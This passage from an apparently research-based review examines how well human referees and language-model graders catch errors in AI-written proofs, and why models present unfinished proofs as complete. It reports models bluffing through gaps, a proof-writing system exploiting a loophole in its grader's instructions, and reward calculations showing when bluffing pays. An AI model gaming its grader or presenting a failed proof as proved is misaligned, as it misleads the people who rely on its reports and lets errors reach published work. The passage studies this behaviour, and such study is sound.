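The most direct evidence that graders miss errors would be AI proofs that experts accepted and someone later showed to be wrong. There are few clear cases, partly because formal refereeing of AI proofs is so new. First Proof's referees accepted 17 proofs in June 2026 and 23 in October. All 40 are public, so other readers may still find faults in them.

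The errors in OpenAI's October release are weaker evidence about human graders. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* states that about half of the results in that release were unverified when they appeared. It also reports that OSVerify, a checking program from its author's own group, found mistakes in each of 11 OpenAI preprints. OpenAI's internal model had overlooked those mistakes, so they don't show what human experts would have missed.

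Mathematics written by people gives a better idea of what expert readers miss. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) covers theorems from 50 papers in one of the most selective mathematics journals. People translated the theorems into a formal language and reviewed the translations, then checked the findings of several AI audits. In 7 of the 50 papers, the printed theorem was false because an assumption was missing.

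Most of the missing assumptions were trivial, comparable to writing that for every whole number n there is a prime larger than n and no larger than 2n. This is false for n = 0, but any reader would understand that n should be positive. The journal's referees may have noticed such omissions and thought them too minor to mention, so 7 out of 50 doesn't measure how often they miss serious errors.

The audits also found mistakes in 11 (22%) of the 50 translations that human reviewers had already approved. Checking a translated statement is a different task from checking a proof, but this figure has an advantage over those from the Open Proof Corpus because it comes from a later check rather than from agreement between reviewers.

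Errors also survive in test problems that specialists use as a reference. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI had to revise 135 of the 350 problems in its FrontierMath benchmark and remove another 12, so 42% contained errors. An AI-assisted review first flagged errors, and a human review followed.

### Studies that plant errors

Researchers could avoid relying on graders' verdicts by planting known errors in a text, then counting how many each reader found and how many no reader found. Nobody seems to have published such a study with mathematicians reading proofs. The closest is probably the study by Inglis and colleagues of a disputed calculus argument, but it tested mathematicians' standards, not how well they find known errors.

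In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested whether AI reviewers could find them. The best system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, made by deleting information rather than inserting a mistake. Many unjustified steps are also omissions, since the argument that should support the claim is missing. Humans reading proofs may do better than AI systems reading psychology papers, but this result is a reason to include deleted arguments in any future test, as well as altered signs and numbers.

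*To Err Is Human* (2025) tested an AI checker on both planted and real errors. The checker found 60% of 90 planted mistakes. It also flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 published papers on artificial intelligence. Human researchers confirmed 263 of them, more than four per paper on average, and considered 86 of those substantive. Authors and reviewers had missed all 263, although reviewers of such papers don't normally check every formula.

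### What helps graders

The Open Proof Corpus used several methods to make human grading more reliable. The simplest is to require two judges to approve a proof. If all faults are equally visible, as in the first column of the table above, 5 of the 435 proofs that both judges accept are wrong, or about 1%, compared with 11% for a single judge. If some faults are hard for everyone to see, as in the second column, a second judge still helps, but much less, and 32 of the 462 proofs that both accept are wrong, or about 7%.

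Marking schemes and written guidelines help judges who see the same gap in a proof reach the same verdict. In the pilot phase, four experienced judges marked about 300 proofs, about 35% of them twice, and Dekoninck and colleagues used the disagreements to clarify how much a correct proof may omit. The team could not eliminate most of the later disagreements by improving the instructions, because clearer rules can't help a judge who doesn't see the gap.

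After several hundred proofs, the team began showing judges a summary by o4-mini that pointed out possible logical gaps and missing steps. The model had instructions not to give a verdict. Judges reported that the summaries helped them find errors considerably faster and more accurately.

The team also checked whether the summaries were steering the judges. It compared how often human verdicts matched o4-mini's before and after the change, and found no significant difference. That result makes it less likely that judges were deferring to the model, but it doesn't measure how many more errors they found. Two judges who read the same summary may also both miss a passage it didn't flag, which would make their oversights less independent.

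## Can language models grade proofs reliably?

The best model graders are now about as reliable as a single human judge on competition proofs, but they are much too lenient on university-level proofs. In a February 2026 test, GPT-5.2 Pro, the strongest of the seven graders, accepted 38% of the proofs that experts had failed. Strict instructions and repeated checks can reduce missed errors, but strict graders also reject more correct proofs. The graders in these studies date from spring 2026 or earlier, and stronger models have appeared since.

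### How a model grader works

A model grader is a language model that receives a problem, a proof and instructions for judging the proof. It may also receive a marking scheme and a reference solution. It returns a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect", or a mark from 0 to 7, usually with a written assessment.

Models generate text partly at random, so the same grader can give different verdicts on the same proof. Users therefore often run it several times and take the majority verdict or the average mark. They can also require more than a majority. At the 2026 IMO, the Nemotron team required all 16 verdicts to be favourable.

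A grader can miss an error or raise a false alarm. Its false-alarm rate is the share of correct proofs that it rejects. Accuracy counts both mistakes together, and it also depends on how many of the test proofs are correct. If 36% are correct, a grader that rejects every proof is 64% accurate.

### From inflated marks to near-human agreement

In spring 2025, model graders were far too generous. Petrov and colleagues had models mark USAMO solutions that human graders had also marked, and o3-mini and Claude 3.7 gave scores up to about 22 times as high as the human ones. The factor is so large partly because the human marks were low. If human graders gave a contestant 1 point out of 42, a model would only have to give 22 points to reach that factor. o4-mini came closer to the human marks but favoured solutions by OpenAI's models.

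Results on the Open Proof Corpus were much better. Dekoninck and colleagues tested graders on 292 of its proofs, 36% of them correct. A single GPT-5 verdict matched the human verdict in 89.3% of cases, and the majority of five matched it in 90.8%. With single verdicts, Grok 4 reached 88.3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 85.4%. GPT-4.1 reached 61.4%, below the 64% that a grader would get by rejecting every proof. Running GPT-5 on the test set cost $118, or about 40 cents a proof.

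These results may differ from the USAMO results because Dekoninck and colleagues used newer models, more problems and carefully written instructions. They also asked only whether each proof was correct, which is easier than choosing a mark from 0 to 7.

The human figure of 90.4% listed beside GPT-5's results is the rate at which two people agreed with each other on all the double-graded proofs in the corpus, not a score on the same test. If the two judges err independently, that rate corresponds to each being right about 95% of the time.

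For a fairer comparison, suppose that 5% of the recorded human verdicts are wrong and that GPT-5 errs independently with probability q. GPT-5 then matches the record when both are right or both are wrong, so

0.893 = 0.95(1 − q) + 0.05q = 0.95 − 0.9q.

This gives q ≈ 0.06. On these assumptions, a single GPT-5 verdict is correct about 94% of the time and a majority of five about 95%, the same as one human judge. The calculation is not in the paper, and it overstates the accuracy of both people and models if they overlook the same faults. GPT-5's figure also has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points, because it is based on 292 proofs.

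Even a precise accuracy figure would not determine the miss rate. GPT-5 gave about 31 wrong verdicts on 187 incorrect proofs and 105 correct ones. Its miss rate could be as high as 17%, if all 31 were incorrect proofs it accepted, or as low as zero, if all 31 were correct proofs it rejected, which would be 30% of the correct proofs.

### Models grading their own proofs

The study compared how accurately four of the proof-writing models graded their own proofs and one another's. Three of the four were less accurate on their own proofs than on those of any other model in the group.

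| Grader | Accuracy on its own proofs | Average accuracy on the other three models' proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.4% | 86.4% |
| o4-mini | 81.3% | 84.7% |
| o3 | 76.9% | 86.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 84.4% | 80.3% |

The four models' proofs were about equally hard for the other models to grade. For each model's proofs, the other three models had an average grading accuracy of between 84% and 85%.

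Dekoninck and colleagues conclude that models struggle to recognise their own mistakes. A likely reason is that whatever leads a model to write a false step also leads it to accept that step when grading. The figures support this explanation but don't prove it, because they don't separate missed errors from false alarms. Each figure also covers only part of the 292 proofs, and o4-mini's gap of 3 points could easily be due to chance.

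That models judge their own work less accurately is a separate problem from o4-mini's inflated marks for OpenAI models at the USAMO. Using another company's model as the grader is a sensible precaution against both.

### University-level proofs

QEDBench tests graders on more advanced mathematics. Gonzalez and colleagues collected proofs by five models for 272 problems at advanced undergraduate and early graduate level. Forty-eight experts spent more than 1,000 hours marking the proofs on a scale from 0 to 1, with 0.9 or more counting as a pass. Seven models then marked the same proofs using marking schemes the experts had refined.

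| Grader | Proofs passed | Flawed proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 67.7% | | |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | about 9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | about 2% |

Experts passed 677 of 1,000 proofs and failed 323. GPT-5.2 Pro accepted 741 of the 1,000, including 38% of those the experts failed, or about 123. About one in six of the proofs it accepted was therefore flawed. The remaining 618 or so were correct, so it rejected about 59 of the 677 correct proofs.

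Pass rates alone are misleading. DeepSeek-V3's pass rate is closest to the experts', but only because its two kinds of mistake largely cancel out. For every 1,000 proofs it graded, it accepted about 128 flawed ones and rejected about 83 correct ones.

All seven graders gave full marks to a proof with a circular step, while an expert gave it half marks. The problem concerned maps φ from a set of numbers to itself that preserve sums and products. The set consists of all a + b√5 with a and b rational. The proof, by OpenAI's o3-deep-research, needed to show that φ(q) = q for every rational q, but its argument assumed this. That equation is true and takes only a few lines to prove. Since φ(1) = 1, adding ones gives φ(m) = m for every positive whole number m. Then n · φ(m/n) = φ(m) = m, so φ(m/n) = m/n, and negative numbers follow by changing signs. A grader that checks only whether each statement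 is true will miss the circular step.

Model graders also gave partial credit for barely starting a proof. One answer by Claude Sonnet 4.5 restated the theorem, said it would prove both directions and stopped mid-word. Experts scored it 0, but five model graders gave it between 0.5 and 0.75. These scores are below the pass threshold, so they aren't counted in the 38%.

Leniency varied by subject, and a grader can penalize harmless gaps as well as excuse real ones. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick's average mark was 0.36 above the experts'. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 marked about 0.15 below the experts, who tend to accept standard steps that an author leaves out.

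GPT-5.2 Pro's 38% miss rate is more than twice the highest rate that GPT-5 could have had on the Open Proof Corpus, even though GPT-5.2 Pro is the newer model. The mathematics was more advanced, but the study's design may also have contributed. The graders had to return a score before they could write out their assessment of the proof. The study also counted a proof with one small, contained error as flawed, and accepting such a proof is a less serious mistake than accepting a circular one.

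### Marks out of seven

An October 2026 study, *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, again used the 2025 USAMO, with 20 models. People wrote 48 solutions by planting errors in correct proofs that should lose a chosen number of points. The most common of the 77 listed errors were logical gaps (27) and misapplied theorems (18). The study measured how well marks agreed, but not how many of the planted errors each grader found.

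Its main measure is quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It penalises each disagreement by the square of its size, so a mark that is 4 points off counts 16 times as much as one that is 1 point off. Two experts reached 0.76. Every model stayed below 0.70, a common minimum for automated scoring in education, when given a marking scheme and a reference solution. Without the scheme and solution, the best model reached 0.53.

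Most models marked too generously when they had the marking scheme. On average, GPT-5's marks were 1.0 point too high, Gemini 3 Pro's 1.4 and GPT-4o's 3.1, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with its reasoning mode on, marked 0.6 points too low. Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked more than a point too high with the scheme and about half a point too low without it. A marking scheme may encourage a grader to award points for any mention of the right idea, even without a proof of it.

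A reference solution made little difference on the Open Proof Corpus, where GPT-5 scored 89.3% without one and 89.0% with one. This is probably because a grader can reject a proof as soon as it finds one serious fault, whereas awarding partial credit, such as 2 or 5 points, requires working out how much of the solution is missing. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* makes the same argument about proof-writing systems and advises against measuring progress by a grader's marks.

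The 48 solutions cover only six problems, which had been public for months, so the models may have seen the answers in training. Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than the errors models make themselves.

### Research-level work without a reference solution

New research has no reference solution or marking scheme. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (Son, Yang and colleagues, February 2026) tested graders without either. University faculty wrote 70 research-level problems with checkable final answers. For each problem, the researchers collected four correct and five incorrect solutions by models, plus the problem writer's own solution. Four open-weight models rated each solution 64 times on a scale from 1 to 10.

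The study measured how well the ratings ranked the solutions, so it gives no miss rates. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, rated a correct solution above an incorrect one about 71% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Its top-rated solution was correct in 67% of cases, compared with about half of all candidates. It rated the expert's solution above the average incorrect one for only 49% of the problems. The experts often wrote tersely, and Son and colleagues suspect that the graders gave too much weight to length and conventional formatting.

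The gap between the ratings of correct and incorrect solutions also shrank sharply on problems the models could rarely solve themselves. These are the problems where a mathematician would most want help checking solutions.

To find out what misled the grader, the researchers examined 112 incorrect solutions that GPT-OSS-120B had rated above average. Of these, 80 (71%) skipped steps that a reader would need to reconstruct the argument, 77 contained incorrect reasoning, and 35 relied on a named result without deriving it or stating its conditions. Many solutions had more than one of these faults. The 112 solutions are not a random sample, because the researchers chose ones that a second method had rated below average.

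That second method gives a model the solution as an example and tests whether it helps the model solve closely related problems whose answers are known. A correct solution should help more than an incorrect one. With GPT-OSS-120B, this method raised the share of correctly ordered pairs from 71% to about 80%, and the expert's solution beat the average incorrect one for 83% of the problems. Someone has to supply the related problems, though, and the experts received about $600 for each set of problems and solutions. On easier contest problems, direct grading by the smaller GPT-OSS-20B worked better than this method, because the model could solve the related problems with or without help.

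### The price of strict instructions

A grader's instructions strongly affect how it treats a doubtful step. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* compared three ways of grading with Gemini 2.5 Pro on 1,000 olympiad solutions that had human marks. The strict instructions told the model to assume a proof was wrong until shown to be right, and to list specific gaps. The paper counted solutions with a human mark of 6 or 7 as correct.

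| Set-up | Flawed proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Strict instructions | 17.2% | 26.1% |
| Strict instructions and three earlier attempts at the problem | 26.9% | 8.8% |
| Standard instructions and a reference solution | 31.7% | 6.2% |

The strict grader's marks matched the human marks least, but it worked best inside a proof-writing system. There, a false alarm only leads to another round of work, while a missed error can end the search with a wrong proof. Someone marking students' work would have different priorities, since a false alarm takes points from a correct answer.

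The fraction of accepted proofs that are wrong depends as much on the share of correct proofs submitted as on the grader. If 500 out of 1,000 proofs are correct, the strict grader accepts about 370 correct proofs and 86 flawed ones, so 19% of what it accepts is wrong. If only 100 are correct, as may happen on very hard problems, the same grader with the same error rates accepts 74 correct proofs and 155 flawed ones, so about two thirds of what it accepts is wrong.

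Instructions can also be too strict to be useful. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, April 2026) tested six models with three sets of instructions on olympiad-level proofs. It measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected, so a grader that always gives the same verdict scores 50%. The models' averages ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But one set of instructions, which demanded a strict step-by-step check, lowered GPT-5.2's score by 27 points. Most models missed almost no errors under these instructions because they rejected so many proofs. GPT-5.2's drop implies that the share of correct proofs it rejected rose by roughly 50 percentage points.

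Gonzalez and colleagues found that changing the marking scheme made almost no difference to how well GPT-5.2 Pro agreed with experts. This is compatible with the result from Naik and colleagues, who changed how the grader was to read the proof and when it should object, rather than which theorems a proof could use without deriving them.

The smaller models in the April study did worse mainly because they missed more errors. Their miss rates were on average 13 points higher than those of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while their false-alarm rates were only 1 point higher. Naik and colleagues describe two common failures. In one, the grader repeats the faulty reasoning and declares it valid. In the other, it supplies the missing argument itself and accepts the proof as if the argument had been there.

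Several of their instructions target these failures. Under one, the model must pretend that it knows little mathematics and must not fill gaps itself. It works through the whole proof a few sentences at a time, quoting them and then checking them. Quoting keeps the assessment to what is written, which should make it harder to supply a missing argument unnoticed. Another instruction makes use of the model's habit of repairing proofs. The model must try to fix the proof, and reject it if it needed a real repair.

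The study did not measure the effect of quoting on its own. When GPT-OSS-120B graded 1,000 solutions, it accepted fewer flawed proofs with the quoting instructions, and with each of ten other specialised sets of instructions, than with a plain request for an assessment. However, the false-alarm rate reached 37.3% with the worst set.

### Many checks instead of one

Repeating a check would help a great deal if the verdicts were independent. Suppose the strict Gemini grader reads each proof three times and accepts it only if all three verdicts are favourable. The miss rate would fall from 17.2% to 0.172³, or about 0.5%, but the false-alarm rate would rise from 26% to 60%. Of the 1,000 proofs, 100 of which are correct, the grader would accept about 40 correct proofs and 5 flawed ones, so the share of accepted proofs that are wrong would fall from two thirds to about a tenth.

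In practice, repeated verdicts by the same model are far from independent. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* cites an earlier proof-writing system whose own grader gave five perfect marks in a row to its solutions for 28 of 30 hard olympiad problems. Most of those solutions were completely wrong, but the system had exploited a loophole in the grader's instructions. In a rerun of that system, one text passed five checks in a row even though it included the sentence "I have not found a complete solution" and went on to present partial results as rigorously proved. A grader that checks only whether the stated claims are correct can pass such a text no matter how many times the check is repeated.

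Majority voting also does not remove a consistent bias. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* reports that taking the most frequent of 16 marks raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's agreement with experts from 0.59 to 0.64. Gemini 3 Pro's agreement stayed at 0.45, and it still over-marked by 1.4 points, because it repeated the same generous judgement.

A more effective method in that study has the model write a justification for every possible mark from 0 to 7. The model then rates how fair the marks are over several rounds, returning more often to the most promising and least certain ones. With this method, Gemini 3 Pro's agreement rose to 0.63 and its over-marking fell to 0.3 points. The method needs a reference solution and a marking scheme, so it cannot be used on new research.

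Another option is to vary the instructions. Naik and colleagues used an AI coding agent to search for instructions that would help GPT-OSS-120B find the errors in 140 flawed proofs. With 12 sets of instructions, at least one check identified the right error in 137 proofs, compared with 108 for the strictest set alone. GPT-5 Mini had labelled the errors, and the researchers inspected only 15 of its labels.

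However, requiring a proof to pass all 12 checks would reject too many correct proofs. If each check independently rejected 10% of correct proofs, together they would reject 72%. A second search for a better balance led to a grader that runs one general check five times and seven specialised checks once each. It accepts a proof if at least 8 of the 12 verdicts are favourable.

On one collection of proofs, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%. The share of proofs that received the same verdict in all three complete runs rose from 77% to 92%. Running the best single set of instructions 12 times helped less, because the runs tended to make the same mistakes. Merging all the instructions into one long request was hardly better than an ordinary request.

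With the 12 checks, GPT-OSS-120B accepted 14% of the flawed proofs and rejected 14% of the correct ones among the 1,000 solutions. Without the checks, GPT-5.2 accepted only 5% of the flawed proofs but rejected more than 14% of the correct ones. Some of the missed errors were minor, because even a proof that human graders gave 6 out of 7 counted as flawed.

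## Why do models present an unfinished proof as finished?

When a language model fails to prove something, its answer rarely includes an admission of failure. Dekoninck and colleagues analysed more than 1,700 incorrect solutions in the Open Proof Corpus and found such an admission in only 114, or less than 7%. OpenAI's o3 generated 109 of those. Training rewards are a likely cause, and in late 2025 DeepSeek trained a model that typically identified the faults in its own failed proofs. But the evidence doesn't yet separate the effect of rewards from the effects of prompts or of models' difficulty in detecting their own mistakes.

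### How often models admit failure

The prompt in that study instructed the models to state clearly if they were unsure of a step or could not prove an intermediate result, and described this as "much preferable" to a false claim. But it also warned that judges would lower the grade for any step without a proper explanation, which gave the models an incentive to make every step look explained.

All six models received the same prompt, so the difference between o3 and the others must come mainly from the models. o3 wrote 892 proofs in the corpus and admitted failure in 109, so it admitted failure in at least 12% of its incorrect proofs. The other five models together wrote more than 800 incorrect solutions and admitted failure in five, less than 1%. Even o3 was more likely to write an incorrect proof than to admit uncertainty.

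Newer figures come from much smaller tests. First Proof's organisers tried their first ten problems on models including GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think before publishing the problems in February 2026. The Sociable, a technology news site, reports that the models confidently produced proofs for all ten, but only two were correct.

| Test | Unsuccessful attempts | Known admissions |
|---|---|---|
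| Open Proof Corpus, June 2025 | More than 1,700 incorrect proofs | 114, of which 109 by o3 |
| First Proof, June 2026 | 19 rejected proofs | 5, of which 3 by Momus |
| First Proof, October 2026 | 22 incorrect proofs and 5 blank answers | 5 blank answers, all by Siege |

The two First Proof counts are lower bounds. Six of the editors' summaries from June don't mention whether the proof admitted a gap, and the October count covers only blank answers, not incorrect proofs that admitted a gap. One model or system accounts for most of the admissions in each test, so the higher shares in 2026 are weak evidence that models in general have become more candid.

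### What might cause it

Developers often train models on mathematics by reinforcement learning. The model writes many solutions, and training makes the kinds that earn high reward more likely. If the reward depends only on the final answer, the quality of the argument doesn't affect it. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model can then earn full reward by reaching the right answer through flawed logic or a lucky error. It reports that models trained this way still often write invalid proofs and accept incorrect ones as valid. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), which Dekoninck and colleagues discuss, also found a notable gap between models' ability to get the final answer right and their ability to write correct proofs.

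Rewards for final answers explain only part of the behaviour, however. A correct answer earns the same reward whether the solution proves it, presents a guess as "clearly" correct, or states that the proof is missing. Only a solution without an answer is sure to earn nothing. This training therefore encourages a model always to answer, but not to hide the gap in its proof.

The results for o3 also fit this explanation poorly. Requiring valid proofs lowered its score far more than Gemini 2.5 Pro's, yet o3 made nearly all the admissions. There is some evidence that habits from answer-only training carry over to proofs. Petrov and colleagues noticed that models solving the 2025 USAMO problems put a final answer in a box even when the problem asked for a proof. But boxing an answer is harmless, and it doesn't show that bluffing also comes from answer-only training.

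Rewarding a model for whole proofs requires a grader, and if the grader sometimes accepts a bluff, the model is rewarded for bluffing. The clearest example is the grading loophole that *Escaping the Cognitive Well* describes, though it comes from a search program rather than from training.

Shao and colleagues had a related problem when training the grader itself. They rewarded their first version for matching experts' scores, so it could earn full reward for a flawed proof by giving the right score and inventing a fault to justify it. They then trained a second model to check whether the reported faults existed and justified the score, and included its rating in the reward. The average quality of the grader's assessments rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on a 0-to-1 scale, while its scores stayed equally accurate. This is experimental evidence that rewarding the right verdict does not ensure sound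 reasons. But the experiment tested a grader, not a model writing proofs, and the quality ratings came from the same kind of checking model that was used in the reward.

A third possible cause is imitation, though this is still conjecture. Models learn from papers and textbooks, whose authors leave out steps and seldom publish failed attempts, so the training text contains many examples of "clearly" and few of "I could not prove this". Imitation may explain why models use such phrases, but it doesn't explain where they use them. A model that simply imitated human authors would skip the easy steps and explain the hard ones, but First Proof's referees found in June 2026 that the systems wrote out routine steps in detail and glossed over the hardest ones.

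Prompts that demand a complete proof may also contribute. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro was given such a prompt in June and bluffed in all four of its rejected proofs, but nobody ran it on the same problems without that instruction, so the effect is unknown. In the Open Proof Corpus, the prompt asked models to admit failure, but five of the six almost never did.

A model may also fail to notice the gap. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* describes a test of this on the ten problems from First Proof's second batch. Its system, Ansatz, has several AI workers that propose intermediate results and a separate verifier that accepts or rejects each one. In one trial, the developers removed the verifier and had the workers, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, review their own results using the verifier's instructions. The workers rejected 3 of 831 submissions (0.4%).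 A fresh verifier then reviewed 206 of the results they had accepted and rejected 20 (about 10%).

The 206 results were not a random sample, and some of the 20 rejections may have been false alarms. Still, the comparison suggests that telling a model to be strict has little effect when it reviews its own work. The workers had marked seven problems as solved, and one of them failed the second review.

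### When a bluff pays

A simple calculation shows how scoring rules affect the choice between bluffing and abstaining. Suppose an accepted proof earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a rejected proof earns −c. A model without a proof can abstain or bluff, and the grader accepts a bluff with probability m. The expected score for bluffing is

m · 1 + (1 − m) · (−c) = m − c(1 − m).

This is positive when m > c/(1 + c), or equivalently when c < m/(1 − m). If wrong proofs carry no penalty, c = 0 and bluffing is the better strategy whenever there is any chance the grader will accept the proof.

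Olympiad marking has no such penalty, because the lowest possible mark is 0. *QED-Nano* (2026) describes a small model trained to write proofs. Its grading instructions give credit for intermediate claims only if the proof justifies them, but they also allow "conservative partial credit" for a step that is plausible but poorly justified. A solver can therefore gain a point by writing down such a step.

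The necessary penalty depends on the grader's miss rate. A single human judge of competition proofs has an estimated miss rate of 9%, so the penalty is 0.09/0.91, or about 0.1 points. GPT-5.2 Pro has a miss rate of 38% on university-level proofs, so the penalty is 0.38/0.62, or about 0.6 points.

These averages are too low for a model trained against the grader, because training reinforces the bluffs that the grader accepts. If a model learned to write bluffs that the grader accepts 90% of the time, the penalty would have to exceed 9 points to deter bluffing. A better grader would then help more than a larger penalty.

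Developers can also reward abstention. If an honest abstention earns *a* points and a wrong proof carries no penalty, bluffing has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the miss rate *m* is greater than *a*. With a 9% miss rate, a reward of 0.1 points for abstaining would remove the gain from bluffing, just as a penalty of 0.1 points for a wrong proof would.

Scoring rules affect a model's behaviour only if they are part of its training or its developer takes them into account. Testing a model doesn't change it, but a developer who wants a high score can change the prompt or add a program that withholds doubtful proofs.

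### Negative scoring in First Proof's third batch

First Proof introduced negative scores in October 2026 to encourage systems to give no answer rather than an incorrect one. Correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, and blank answers and openly partial results received 0. A wrong proof that gets −1 corresponds to c = 1 in the calculation above, so bluffing scores better on average than a blank answer only if the referees accept the wrong proof more than half the time. If they miss 9% of wrong proofs, the expected score for a bluff is 0.09 − 0.91 = −0.82. Even with a score of −0.5 for a wrong proof, it would be about −0.37.

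In practice, a system usually has only an estimate, q, of the probability that its proof is correct. Suppose referees accept every correct proof and 9% of incorrect ones. The chance of acceptance is then q + 0.09(1 − q). At the full penalty, submitting is better than not submitting if this chance exceeds one half, which means q must be above about 45%.

The following totals illustrate how the full penalty could change a ranking if every correct answer scored 1 and every wrong one −1. The real scores could lie in between.

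| System | Correct | Wrong | Blank | Illustrative total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 9 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Siege | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| MerLean | 4 | 6 | 0 | −2 |
| Humanize | 0 | 10 | 0 | −10 |

Under negative scoring, MerLean would finish three points behind Siege despite solving one more problem. GPT-6 Astra would still have gained by answering everything, since it was right more often than wrong. It could have improved its total only by recognising and withholding one or more of its three wrong proofs. Negative scoring therefore rewards a system for judging its own work accurately, not just for being cautious.

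First Proof's headline result was the number of problems solved, which is the same whether a developer submits a wrong proof or no answer. A developer who cares mainly about that number therefore has no reason to withhold a doubtful proof.

There is little sign that the new rule changed behaviour. Only ProofCouncil and OpenAI took part in both June and October, and neither deliberately left a problem blank in either test. Siege left out problems 3, 4, 8, 9 and 10, but it has no earlier result for comparison. Its abstentions may reflect the scoring rule, its general design or the underlying model.

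Abstaining also has drawbacks. At least one other system solved each of the five problems that Siege left blank. The rule gives a blank page the same score as an honest partial result, even though the partial result can be much more useful, as ProofCouncil's answer to Guth's problem was in June.

### Training a model to assess its own proofs

DeepSeekMath-V2, released in November 2025, is the main attempt to train a model to assess its own proofs honestly. Shao and colleagues had found that when they prompted a model to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to rate the proof as correct even when a separate grader could easily find flaws.

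To train the grader first, they collected 17,503 competition problems, generated proofs for them and had experts score a sample. The experts gave 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a generally sound proof with minor errors or omissions, and 0 to a fundamentally flawed one. The grader learned to reproduce these scores, and the second model described above checked the faults the grader reported.

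The proof-writing model then had to follow each proof with an assessment and a score of its own. If the grader gives the proof a score of s, the model gives itself s′, and the assessment has a quality of t between 0 and 1, the reward is

0.76 · s + 0.24 · t · (1 − |s′ − s|).

A response in the wrong format receives no reward. The table shows the reward when the written assessment is of full quality (t = 1).

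| Grader's score for the proof | Model's score for itself | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |

A model receives a reward of 0.24 for admitting that its proof is worthless and nothing for calling the same proof perfect. A correct proof still earns much more than an admission, so the model can't do well by giving up on every problem.

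The prompt reinforces this rule. It describes the worst possible response as a wrong solution falsely claimed to be correct, and it lets the model report problems that it could not fix. It also requires the model to prove any result it cites from a paper. This requirement would rule out bluffs such as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's "Quoted Theorem", but research papers could not follow it because they must build on published work.

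The reward has a weakness if the grader can miss errors. Suppose the grader gives a bluff a score of 1 with probability 9% and otherwise gives it 0, and all written assessments are of full quality. The model then has three options:

- It can bluff and claim that the proof is complete, for an expected reward of 0.09.
- It can leave the gap open in the proof and admit it in the assessment, for a reward of 0.24.
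- It can bluff in the proof and admit the gap in the assessment, for an expected reward of 0.76 · 0.09 + 0.24 · 0.91, or about 0.29.

The best option, by a small margin, is to bluff in the proof and admit it afterwards. This calculation is not in the paper, and it ignores the larger reward for repairing the proof. Someone who reads the whole response will find the admission, but a program that extracts only the proof will discard it. Once the proof is written, calling it correct gets a higher reward than admitting the gap only if the grader accepts the proof more than half the time, which is the same threshold as for First Proof's full penalty.

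With a large search, the trained model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. Mathematical experts marked these proofs. The search started with 64 proofs of each problem and 64 assessments of each proof, and stopped when a proof passed all 64 assessments or after 16 rounds.

The evidence on self-assessment is more limited. Shao and colleagues report that the model typically identified the real faults in its solutions to problems it had not fully solved, but they don't give a rate to compare with the 114 admissions in the Open Proof Corpus. In another test, the model made 32 attempts at each of 31 IMO shortlist problems and chose the one it scored highest. The chosen proofs were considerably better than average, which suggests that its scores at least partly reflected the quality of the proofs. But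 DeepSeek's own grader judged them, and the proof-writing model had started from a version of that grader, so both may have overlooked the same errors.

Shao and colleagues combined a new grader, a new reward and a prompt that asked for candour, so the result also doesn't show which change made the difference. Training the same model without the 0.24 share of the reward given for self-assessment would show how much it contributes.

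Some newer systems have a separate verifier decide whether a proof is finished, instead of training the model that writes it to be candid. When the developers of Ansatz ran the full system on First Proof's second batch in September 2026, it recorded two of the ten problems as unsolved after the first run. It later solved one of them and reached a partial result on the other. This avoids relying on a model's assessment of its own proof, but the recorded status is only as reliable as the verifier.

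### Is "dishonest" the right word?

The mathematician Daniel Litt thinks models make a different kind of error from students. "Students make errors, but they're definitely not trying to make errors," he told Scientific American. "The models are not very honest."

Shao and colleagues describe much the same behaviour as a failure by the model to evaluate its own work as rigorously as a dedicated grader would, which is a lack of skill rather than an attempt to deceive. Yet in their prompt they warn the model not to "lie" or "cheat" and threaten a penalty if it does.

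Both accounts have some support. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept citing an irrelevant geometry problem when it was stuck, which would look evasive in a person. The Ansatz workers accepted almost everything they had written even when instructed to look for faults, as one would expect if they could not detect the faults. Neither observation establishes what a model represents internally when it writes "clearly".

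Litt's word fairly describes how the text misleads its reader, but there is too little evidence to support a claim about intent. The distinction matters mainly for choosing a remedy. If a model can already identify a gap, rewarding it for disclosing the gap should help. If it can't, it must first learn to find gaps. Shao and colleagues followed that order in each round of DeepSeek's training, teaching the model to grade proofs before they trained it to write them.

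## Which unjustified steps does a formal proof checker rule out?

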